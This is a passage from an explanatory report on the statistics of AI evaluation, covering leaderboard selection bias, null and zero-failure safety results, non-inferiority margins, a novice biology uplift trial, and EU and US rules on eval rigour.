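The bias is smaller when there are more questions and less searching. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Scoring every shortlisted prompt on one set of questions and reporting the best gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. Not all of that gap is bias, because the reference gives almost equal weight to every shortlisted prompt (one that scores 5 points higher gets only 5% more weight). It is therefore close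 to the score of an average prompt, and the best prompt may really be better than average. Choosing a prompt on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half is a better guide to the size of the bias. This gave scores 0.2 to 1.8 points lower than the best-of-all scores, though part of that difference comes from having fewer questions to choose with.

### Variants that nobody reports

A developer who knows how many variants were tried can correct for that number, but a reader often doesn't know it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this problem on Chatbot Arena, which scores each model by its wins in visitors' votes and the strength of its opponents. They found that companies could test several unreleased versions privately and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions privately before releasing Llama 4.

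To see how much scores could differ by chance alone, the team submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting each company to a fixed number of versions at a time, such as three. Several of these researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

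Arena, as the site is now called, disputed much of this in a published reply. It said the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that submits many versions benefits from this noise. The copies' scores had standard errors of about 11 points, so the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 20 points too high.

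The reply has a stronger point about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated benefit of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these numbers depend on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily, and put the real benefit at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports that order of magnitude. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 would be about 14 points too high. Arena added that the bias disappears as new votes arrive after release. New votes do reduce the bias, as new questions do for an ablation, but if the old votes stay in the average, an equal number of new ones only halves it.

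Singh and colleagues also disagreed with Arena about whether the practice was secret, calling it an unstated policy. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, had published rules for anonymous testing of unreleased models in March 2024. But Arena promised in its reply that a future version of the rules would state that companies may test several variants, which suggests the earlier rules had not made this clear. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena had skipped the main issue in its first public response, which was that companies could choose the best of dozens of scores and leave the rest unpublished.

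The April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still let companies test several versions of a model and see the results privately. Arena now marks the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes have come in, which corrects most of the score inflation. The label does not show how many versions a company tried, or whether the company picked the one that best suited Arena's voters at the expense of other uses.

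Outsiders don't know how many hidden variants a company tried, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many it could have tried before a published lead stopped being significant. The number depends on how similar the variants' scores are, because near-copies give a company fewer chances to get lucky. In their examples, 27 related variants require the same significance threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models on six fixed evals, one lead that passed the ordinary significance test would no longer be significant if the developer had tried three or more variants. Of 394 claims that one model was better than the next in the ranking, 391 were not significant even assuming no hidden variants.

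For an ablation, developers can publish the number of variants, the score of each one, how they chose the winner, and which seeds and questions they used only for confirmation. Registering a plan beforehand makes the number of variants easier to check. Instead of "recipe B gained 5 points", the report could then say "recipe B was the best of ten, 5 points ahead in the first round and 1.2 points ahead on six new seeds, with a standard error of 1.0". A developer might reasonably use recipe B on that evidence, but a reader would know not to count on the gain.

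## Judging a finding of no difference or no harm

Developers also publish claims that something made no difference, for example that a safeguard does not reduce a model's ability or that a new model gives no dangerous help. The evidence is often a comparison that found no statistically significant difference. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned doctors against concluding from such a result that there is no difference. They considered this a far greater problem than treating every statistically significant difference as important.

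A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be just as compatible with a large one. Suppose a safeguard really lowers a model's HumanEval score by 5 points, and the paired differences vary as much as they did between A and B. The chance of missing the loss depends on the number of problems:

| Problems | Chance of finding "no significant difference" |
|---|---|
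| 50 | 90% |
| 164 | 77% |
| 656 | 31% |
| 2,400 | Less than 1% |

The smaller an experiment is, the more likely it is to miss a real difference. This usually hurts a developer who hopes to show that one version of a model is better than another, but it helps a developer who hopes to show that a safeguard doesn't reduce performance.

Reflection AI made this error in its report on Beam. It ran a small trial to test whether Beam helps novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than another model, Kimi K3, does. The average scores differed by 6.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The company cited the small sample and an outlier in concluding that neither model gives novices material help, but a small sample is a reason to draw no conclusion. Even a precise comparison would show only whether one model helps more than the other, and both might help a great deal.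 Reflection AI does say that it treats the trial as one of several pieces of evidence.

Low power was common in language research before today's models existed. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined GLUE, then a standard collection of language tests. One of its tests, with 1,725 pairs of sentences, had 80% power to detect a gain of about 1.6 points, but the papers that claimed a record on it had improved on their baselines by only 0.6 points on average. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the published comparisons they collected had adequate power. A researcher who found no significant gain on such a test could easily have abandoned a useful method.

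### No failures in 50 attempts

Safety tests often end with no failures at all. Suppose testers send a model 50 harmful requests and it refuses every one. If it really fulfils a share p of such requests, and the trials are independent, the chance of 50 refusals is (1 − p)^50. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058.

With 95% one-sided confidence, the true rate could therefore be as high as 5.8%. (A two-sided 95% interval would end at 7.1%, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on that side.)

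| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut for surgeons whose patients have had no complications. For more than 30 patients, the upper bound on the complication rate is about 3 divided by the number of patients. Supporting a 1% bound takes 299 trials if none fail, but a test that allows for one failure must be planned with 473.

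A rate of 1% may still be too high if people can keep trying. Someone with a 1% chance on each independent attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

The upper bound is also a poor substitute for a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. Suppose an old safeguard failed in 4 of 200 trials and a new one in none of 50. The upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.5% for the old safeguard and 5.8% for the new one, so a developer who ranks safeguards by their bounds would keep the old one despite its known failures. A Bayesian analysis gives a full range of plausible rates, but the result depends on the prior. With no failures in 50 trials, two common priors that are meant to be neutral give average rates of 1.9% and 1.0%.

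### Why the true rate may be above the bound

The formula assumes independent trials. If the 50 requests are really five requests, each worded ten ways, and the model treats all wordings of a request alike, the testers have only five independent results, and the upper bound rises to 45%. Because every trial had the same outcome, the testers can't estimate the correlation between wordings from these trials. They have to use other models' results, as with evals that draw on few sources.

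The bound also applies only to failures that the test could have found. Finding them can take elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools or repeated attempts to get a model to show what it can do. Testers who stop after one plain request learn little about what a determined attacker could extract. If the grader misses half of the harmful answers, 50 apparent refusals are compatible with a true rate of harmful answers as high as 11.6%.

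Medical researchers call this problem a lack of assay sensitivity, which is a trial's ability to detect a difference that exists. The European Medicines Agency discusses it in a draft, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). A badly run trial tends to make two treatments look more alike than they are, which raises the risk of falsely declaring them equivalent but not the risk of falsely declaring one better. The draft's preferred design includes a placebo group, so that researchers can check whether the trial detects the known effect of the established drug. AI testers can run a similar check by trying the same attacks on a version of the model without the safeguard. If they can't get harmful answers from that version either, their failure against the protected one is little evidence that the safeguard works.

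People may also use a model after its release in ways the trials didn't cover. Suppose 299 trials without a failure covered only short conversations in English. If a tenth of real use is long conversations, and the safeguard fails in 20% of those, the overall failure rate is at least 2%, twice the 1% upper bound from the trials.

### Deciding in advance what difference would be tolerable

To show that a difference is small, a developer must first set a margin, which is the largest difference they would tolerate. An equivalence test requires the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie between minus the margin and plus the margin. A non-inferiority test requires only that the interval rule out the new version being worse by more than the margin. For a claim about dangerous ability, the whole interval for the increase must lie below the largest tolerable increase. The EMA applies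 the same logic to drug safety, where the aim is to rule out an unacceptable rise in harmful reactions.

Suppose a developer adds a safeguard to a model and decides beforehand to accept a loss of up to 3 percentage points on HumanEval. The original model solves 82 of the 164 problems. The model with the safeguard solves 79: it fails twelve that the original solved and solves nine that the original failed. The change is −1.8 points with a standard error of 2.8, so the 95% interval runs from −7.3 to +3.6.

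This interval includes zero, so the loss is not significant. It also extends well below −3, so the developer has not shown that the loss is tolerable. The developer should report the result as inconclusive because the test was too small. The table compares this result with three others, assuming the models disagree on the same share of problems.

| Problems | Observed change (points) | 95% interval | Significant? | Loss shown to be under 3 points? |
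|---|---|---|---|---|
| 164 | −1.8 | −7.3 to +3.6 | No | No |
| 2,000 | −1.8 | −3.4 to −0.3 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | −1.8 | −2.5 to −1.1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2,000 | 0.0 | −1.6 to +1.6 | No | Yes |

In the third row, the safeguard has a real negative effect that the developer had already agreed to accept. A significance test alone would have counted against the safeguard.

Showing that a loss is tolerable takes a lot of data. The power formula given earlier implies that the developer would need about 1,100 problems for an 80% chance of showing this if the safeguard causes no true loss, and about 2,500 if it causes a loss of 1 point.

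A wider margin is easier to meet, but EMA's draft strongly discourages setting or changing the margin after seeing the data, and it requires researchers to justify the margin by what the loss would mean for patients. If no feasible trial could exclude a difference that matters, the researchers should say so instead of picking a margin they can meet. An older EMA guideline, which the draft is meant to replace, adds that no rule can give the right margin for every situation. For a model's dangerous abilities, choosing the margin is partly a political decision, as is deciding who has to prove that the model stays within it.

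### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A null result can leave much uncertain, even in a careful test of whether AI gives dangerous practical help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from.

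The models dated from mid-2025 and included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 available for the last two weeks. They ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

The main outcome, which the team registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Difference in points (95% interval) |
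|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |

None of the differences was significant. The first row represents four people with AI and five without. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 successes for the difference to be significant.

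The trial had much less power than planned. Its designers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, and about 75 people per group would have given 90% power to detect that gap. So few people finished that Hong and colleagues later estimated the power at 36% if AI doubled the odds of success and 73% if it tripled them. Power calculated after a trial can mislead, and Card and colleagues advise against basing it on the observed effect. Hong's team instead assumed the effect sizes and took only the internet group's success rate from the data. Their estimates may still be too high, because the main result used Fisher's exact test, which is conservative when counts are small. Calculating power directly for that test gives about 23% and 59%.

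The result still excludes some large effects. The upper end of the interval, 6.9 points, is far below the planned gap of 21.6 points and below the 15-point gap that biology experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) had predicted on average. But a 6.9-point increase would still double the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.5%. The interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

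Whether this counts as evidence of safety depends on the margin, which the team had not set. The interval would meet a limit of 10 extra successes per 100 novices but not a limit of five. If AI made no difference, a trial would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of meeting the stricter limit. The trial of 153 people cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors.

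A narrow interval can also mislead when the task is very hard. If nobody in either group had finished, the interval for the difference would have run from about −5 to +5 points, which is narrower than the actual interval. But the trial would have provided no evidence about whether AI helps people who have a realistic chance of succeeding.

The other results lean towards a modest benefit from AI. People with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group completed this task, a significant difference. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks because the analysis excludes some randomised participants and the team did not correct for testing several outcomes.

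After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. These results are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, but they make it hard to read the trial as showing no effect.

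### How others have used the trial

In its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the nonprofit that ran the trial, Active Site, expresses "some confidence" that AI did not have a large effect. That is a fair reading if "large" means at least a tripling. The summary adds that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result.

Later papers repeat these cautions to different degrees. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, mentions the low power, the age of the models and the signs of benefit on individual steps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, lists the trial with two earlier non-significant results, from OpenAI and the research organisation RAND, as "limited evidence" of a substantial increase in capability. It mentions the trial's gains in intermediate progress but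 not its low power. Having several non-significant results is not evidence of no effect, and if they all point in the same direction, combining their data may even reveal an effect.

The trial gave forecasters good reason to change their minds, because it excluded gains as large as many of them had expected. METR reports that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after respondents saw the result and each other's forecasts.

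A result for novices in a laboratory does not carry over to other kinds of work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology tasks, and AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy with AI was about three and a half times as high as without it.

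The result also does not carry over to newer models. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, including the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong assembly method. When they tested models from 2026, the advice was more accurate. Better-trained users might also have got more help, because 40% of the AI group in the trial never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

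## What official guidance and developers' reports ask for and show today

The main official texts in the EU and the United States set no minimum number of questions or runs for an AI evaluation, and no confidence level for its results, so a developer can claim to have followed them whether it tests a model on 50 questions or 5,000. The texts differ in legal force and in how much they require developers to disclose, and to whom.

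### The European Code of Practice

The EU has the most detailed rules. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The article does not specify what this requires for sample sizes or error bars.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a fuller text, the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of its *Safety and Security Chapter*. Companies can use the chapter to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and companies that do not sign the code can comply by other means. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs said they expected only about 5 to 15 companies to come under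 these rules.

Before releasing a model, a company that has signed must carry out a full risk assessment. Appendix 3 requires the evals in that assessment to have "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts:

| Part | Meaning | Examples of how to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting | Large enough samples, measuring statistical significance and power, rerunning the eval under different conditions |
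| External validity | Results are a suitable guide to behaviour outside the test | Documenting how the test differs from real use |
| Reproducibility | The same data, code and conditions give consistent results | Repetition by independent researchers, giving regulators the data and code |

Sample size, significance and power appear only in the first row, and the chapter never refers to standard errors or confidence intervals. The items in the last column are only examples, because the lists begin with "e.g." rather than "including", which in the chapter's glossary introduces a minimum that companies have to meet. A company could therefore skip the power calculation and argue that its other checks were enough.

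The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could reply that the Code also requires evals to be at least "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, beyond the best practice that providers already accept. On that reading, a company that signed might have to use clustered standard errors or paired comparisons, even though the Code mentions neither. The Code doesn't specify which methods count as state of the art.

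Deterministic software easily passes a reproducibility test because it gives the same score on every rerun, whether or not that score is typical.

The Code leaves each company to decide how far below a danger threshold a result has to be, which is the most important statistical decision. Companies define risk tiers in terms of measurable capabilities and apply an "appropriate" safety margin. The margin has to allow for uncertainty in the assessment. The Code's examples are weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments, and they don't include sampling error.

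Suppose a company sets a tier at 60% on a test of 100 independent questions, and its model scores 55%. The Wilson interval runs from 45% to 64%. From this result, one company could report that the model is below the tier, while another could treat the tier as reached because the interval includes 60%. With the same score on 1,000 questions, the interval would run from 52% to 58%, and both would report that the model is below the tier.

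Companies also run "lighter-touch" evals during and after training, at points they choose, and these need not follow the rules on rigour in Appendix 3. The exemption suits quick internal checks, but the results also help determine whether the company carries out a deeper assessment between releases, so noise in a small eval can affect whether that assessment happens.

### When a new model counts as no riskier than an old one

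The Code exempts a company from using independent external evaluators and publishing a summary of its risk report if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the process. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on any relevant lightweight benchmark, "within a negligible margin of error".

This is a claim of no difference, and its meaning depends on how the company treats error. Suppose the company compares two equally capable models on ten benchmarks with independent errors. With no allowance for error, the new model would score at or below the old one on all ten only about once in a thousand comparisons, so almost every harmless model would fail.

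If the company allows 1.96 standard errors on each benchmark, an equally capable model passes all ten 78% of the time. But that allowance is large on a small benchmark. With 164 questions and scores near 50%, it is 7.7 points by Wang's rule of thumb, so a new model that was really 4 points better would still pass that benchmark more than 80% of the time. Cutting the allowance to 1 point would take about 9,600 independent questions.

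The Code also calls for companies to allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". This seems to conflict with the first provision, which lets the new model score slightly higher because the measurement is imprecise. A safety margin would make imprecision count against the exemption. The Code doesn't explain how to combine the two.

### What regulators and the public receive

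A company that signs the Code must send the AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. The report contains all eval results relevant to the model's systemic risks. It explains how the company ran and scored each eval, what it did to elicit the model's abilities, and how scores compare across model versions and settings. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them.

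The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant eval, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can expose a badly broken test, but they easily miss a moderate fault. If a grader marks 10% of answers wrongly, five samples will include none of these mistakes 59% of the time. If 30% of answers are affected, the same share as OpenAI's estimate of broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, all five will look fine 17% of the time. Finding one mistake in five samples would show that a problem exists but not how common it is, since the exact 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0.5% to 72%.

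Evaluators also need time and computing power to repeat a test. The Code describes at least 20 business days as an appropriate evaluation time for most risks and methods. It requires a compute budget that allows for reruns, but does not specify how many. It also requires enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that could make a model look less capable than it is. These provisions help prevent weak testing, which would make a finding of no danger unconvincing.

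The public gets much less, because companies publish only a summary of the model report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove commercially sensitive information. The summary must describe the results at a high level but need not give the number of questions. Outsiders may learn more from independent evaluators, who must be given free access after a model's release. A company can't normally delay those evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

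### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 24 August, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler (2026) in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it asked providers of the most capable models additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

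A Commission spokesman told journalists on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

These powers matter for statistics because they let the AI Office request data that the Code doesn't require companies to volunteer, or rerun a test. Its capacity is limited. The evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The chairs who led the Code's drafting had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit.

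### Voluntary guidance in the United States

The main American guidance on evals is a voluntary draft. NIST released the first public draft of AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark evaluations, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes its practices as preliminary and meant mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems. The international network's guidance of July 2026 still cited the first draft of AI 800-2.

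The draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and qualify their claims, according to Executive Gov, a news site about US federal agencies. A comment that Princeton University researchers sent to NIST discusses the draft practice by practice. The draft names two sources of variation that add together: the sampling of a model's answers and the hypothetical sampling of test questions. These correspond to the generation and question variance in Miller's and Wang's formulas.

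The draft also warns that prompt format and test conditions can introduce further random or systematic variation that an analysis may not account for. It advises evaluators to consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages, and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Following all of this guidance would give readers a good basis for judging one finished model but not a training recipe, because neither of the two named sources of variation includes the training seed.

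NIST's AI 800-3, the February report on mixed models, is not binding either. NIST presents its methods as additional options and leaves evaluators to choose a method that suits their goals and data.

The Princeton researchers want the final version of AI 800-2 to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The draft treats the number of attempts per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers also ask evaluators to report how serious the failures are. They argue that an agent which is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work, but not to work alone.

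Their own protocol of five runs per task is enough to estimate average consistency across a large benchmark, but five runs are too few to show that an agent is reliable on any particular task. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time will pass all five about one time in three.

Running an evaluation more times also doesn't correct errors in its answer key. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the researchers found that agents looked overconfident because the benchmark marked some correct solutions wrong. When they kept only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent's measured ability to predict its own success improved.

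The researchers compare AI with aviation, where a system must meet a reliability target before it enters service, and the target depends on what would happen if it failed. They think AI evaluations could adopt similar thresholds.

NIST has begun to extend its guidance to other kinds of evidence. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it released a draft on 24 November 2026 about studies of uplift, meaning how much AI improves people's ability to do something. The laboratory trial with 153 novices was an uplift study. The draft is open for comment until 22 February. An earlier NIST draft proposes templates for public documentation of datasets and models and is open for comment until 16 September, according to the CADE Project's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*.

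In August, officials finalised the White House's voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but they had not made it public by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not check what it includes on sample size or uncertainty.

### State laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are binding, but neither sets a sample size, a number of runs or an error rate. SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

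SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban could apply to a company that presented a small, inconclusive test as proof of safety, but the law does not define when a statistical claim becomes misleading.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger in that it required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. The governor signed the Act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

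### Advice for independent evaluators

The most practical official advice comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, the UK and the United States. It completed its guidance around a July meeting in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for third-party evaluators and has no legal force.

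It recommends several attempts per question and, where possible, a power analysis to choose the number of questions. It also advises reporting standard errors or intervals, though only in one line of a list of common problems. The glossary describes preregistration as best practice, with evaluators writing and approving their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start work on the model.

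To avoid the bias that comes from tuning prompts on the final test questions, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the reported score. On HumanEval, that would leave only 33 to 49 problems for the reported score and raise the standard error at a score of 50% from 3.9 points to between 7.1 and 8.7. The split would remove a bias of perhaps a few points but roughly double the random error. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

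The guidance does not cover how to interpret results. It also excludes tests of safeguards and studies of human uplift, although both are common in safety reports.

### What published results allow a reader to check

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in August 2025, sets out what developers should report about chemical and biological evals and includes a three-page template. Developers who use it describe the test questions, the grading and the methods they used to elicit the model's abilities, and they report the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. STREAM measures how much a report discloses, not how good the eval was. If a developer reported a single run on 20 questions, readers would know that the result could support only weak conclusions.

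Results published in 2026 vary widely in what they disclose and in what their error bars cover:

| Result | Size of the test | Uncertainty reported | Important variation left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, listed by Snorkel AI | 89 tasks, repeated attempts | Plus or minus 2.1 points | Choice of tasks, scaffold |
| Coding agents tested by Bjarnason and colleagues | 500 tasks, ten runs each | Standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points between runs | Choice of tasks |
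| Laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues | 153 people, five tasks | 95% interval from −9.9 to +6.9 points for the main outcome | Newer models, other kinds of work |
| Reflection AI's virus-planning trial of Beam | Small sample | Difference of 6.2 points, not significant | Effect of one outlier |

The analysis by Messing in the first row required access to the results of individual attempts. The leaderboard's averages alone could not be used to add the variation between tasks and scaffolds to Terminal-Bench's published intervals.

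Access to transcripts was just as useful for the laboratory trial. Rodriguez and colleagues found wrong advice in the participants' conversations, which they could not have learned from the success rates alone. A reader would need each participant's score to judge the Beam trial, because a single outlier can change the result of a small trial.

The Code gives regulators much of this information, or lets them ask for it, but it guarantees the public very little:

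| What a reader needs | What it makes possible | What the Code provides |
|---|---|---|
| Score and number of questions | A Wilson interval, if the questions are independent | Results go to the AI Office, while the public may get only a high-level summary |
| Question-level results for both models | Paired and clustered standard errors | No explicit requirement |
| Several attempts at each question | An estimate of generation noise | Reruns are one example of good practice |
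| The model's answers | A check on the grader | Five random samples for the AI Office, and more on request |
| Scores from several training seeds | A test of a claim about a training recipe | Nothing |

Even a careful reader of a public report may therefore have to use a less precise analysis than the developer could, such as an unpaired comparison of recipes A and B instead of a paired one.

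## A statistical standard for evidence cited in regulation

Official texts on AI evaluation largely let the company running a test decide how large it should be and how to treat its error. Drug regulators, courts, government agencies and measurement laboratories also have to make decisions from uncertain measurements, and have had decades to write rules for doing so. Most of those rules apply to AI evals with some adjustment.

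### Rules from four older fields

For a trial meant to confirm that a drug works, regulators expect the company to write down the main outcome, the number of patients and the main analysis before it sees any results. The rules are in FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, the US edition of a guideline that regulators and drug companies agreed on internationally in 1998. By convention, the chance of declaring a useless drug effective is at most 5%, and the chance of missing an effective one is 10% to 20%.

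The international body that issued the guideline warns in an addendum that people may misunderstand a reported treatment effect if it isn't clearly described (ICH, 2020). The addendum has companies define an estimand, the exact quantity the trial estimates, including how the analysis treats events such as a patient stopping the drug. NIST similarly tells evaluators to choose between benchmark and generalized accuracy. In an AI eval, the events to account for are refusals, crashed tools and answers that hit the length limit. They can matter a great deal, as the cut-off answers did in Messing's MMLU test.

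Preregistration, which means recording the plan publicly or with a third party beforehand, is a weaker safeguard in AI than in medicine. A drug company can't know a trial's results before it treats the patients, but an AI developer can run an eval privately and then register the plan. The date on the plan proves little unless the developer had no access to the questions, so an outside body has to withhold them or write new ones after registration.

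In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. Judges can consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and its acceptance among scientists. *Daubert* doesn't bind regulators, but the error rate is useful because it describes a whole procedure rather than one result, as a confidence interval does. In 2016, a council of presidential science advisers reviewed the matching of bullets to guns. From the one study it considered well designed, it estimated a false-match rate of 1 in 66, with an upper bound of 1 in 46.

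AI testers can measure an error rate in the same way, by running their full procedure on models known to have a dangerous ability and counting how often they miss it. This takes more than a handful of models, because if testers miss the ability in one of ten models, the exact 95% confidence interval for their miss rate runs from 0.3% to 45%.

Guidelines that the Office of Management and Budget issued in 2002 hold US agencies to a higher standard for "influential" information, which an agency expects to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. The agency must disclose enough about its data and methods for a qualified outsider to get similar results from the same data. Where privacy or trade secrets prevent that, the agency must run especially rigorous robustness checks and document them. This rule suits AI evals with confidential questions.

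The most directly usable rule comes from metrology, the science of measurement. When a laboratory checks whether a product meets a limit, it can tighten the limit by an allowance for measurement uncertainty, called a guard band, and accept only readings inside the stricter limit. The same arithmetic applies to AI thresholds because they are also limits on measured quantities. However, a laboratory can calibrate its scales against a reference weight, while AI evaluators have no equivalent standard for measuring a model's ability to write malware.

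### Three levels of evidence

These rules suggest a standard whose strictness depends on how a result is used. Each level includes the requirements of the levels before it.

| Use of the result | What the developer provides |
|---|---|
| Any result cited as evidence | The number of questions, groups of related questions, runs, training seeds and prompts, and a statement of what the interval covers |
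| A claim that one variant is better, worse or no different | A paired analysis, and disclosure of every variant tried |
| A claim that triggers or lifts a legal duty | A prespecified test, question-level data for a reviewer, and independent replication |

The first level takes almost no extra work because the developer already has the information. The second takes some analysis but no new data, and only the third needs outsiders. The recitals of the EU's Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, support this kind of grading because they tie the level of detail in documentation to the size of the risk.

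For recipe A, a first-level report would read: "The model solved 82 of 164 HumanEval problems (50%, 95% interval 42% to 58%), with one answer per problem, one training seed and one prompt. The interval accounts for variation in the choice of problems and the sampled answers, but not in the seed, prompt or grader." A second-level report would add that B's model scored 3 points higher than A's, with a paired 95% interval from −5 to +11, and that B was the only variant tried. The developer could not claim that B was better or that the two were equal.

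As an example of the third level, suppose a rule lets a company skip outside testing if its new model is less than 5 points better at programming than a model that has already been tested this way. The company cites B's HumanEval result to claim the exemption. B's lead is 3.0 points with a standard error of 4.1, so its one-sided 95% upper bound is 3.0 + 1.645 × 4.1 = 9.7 points. This is above the 5-point limit, so the company doesn't qualify.

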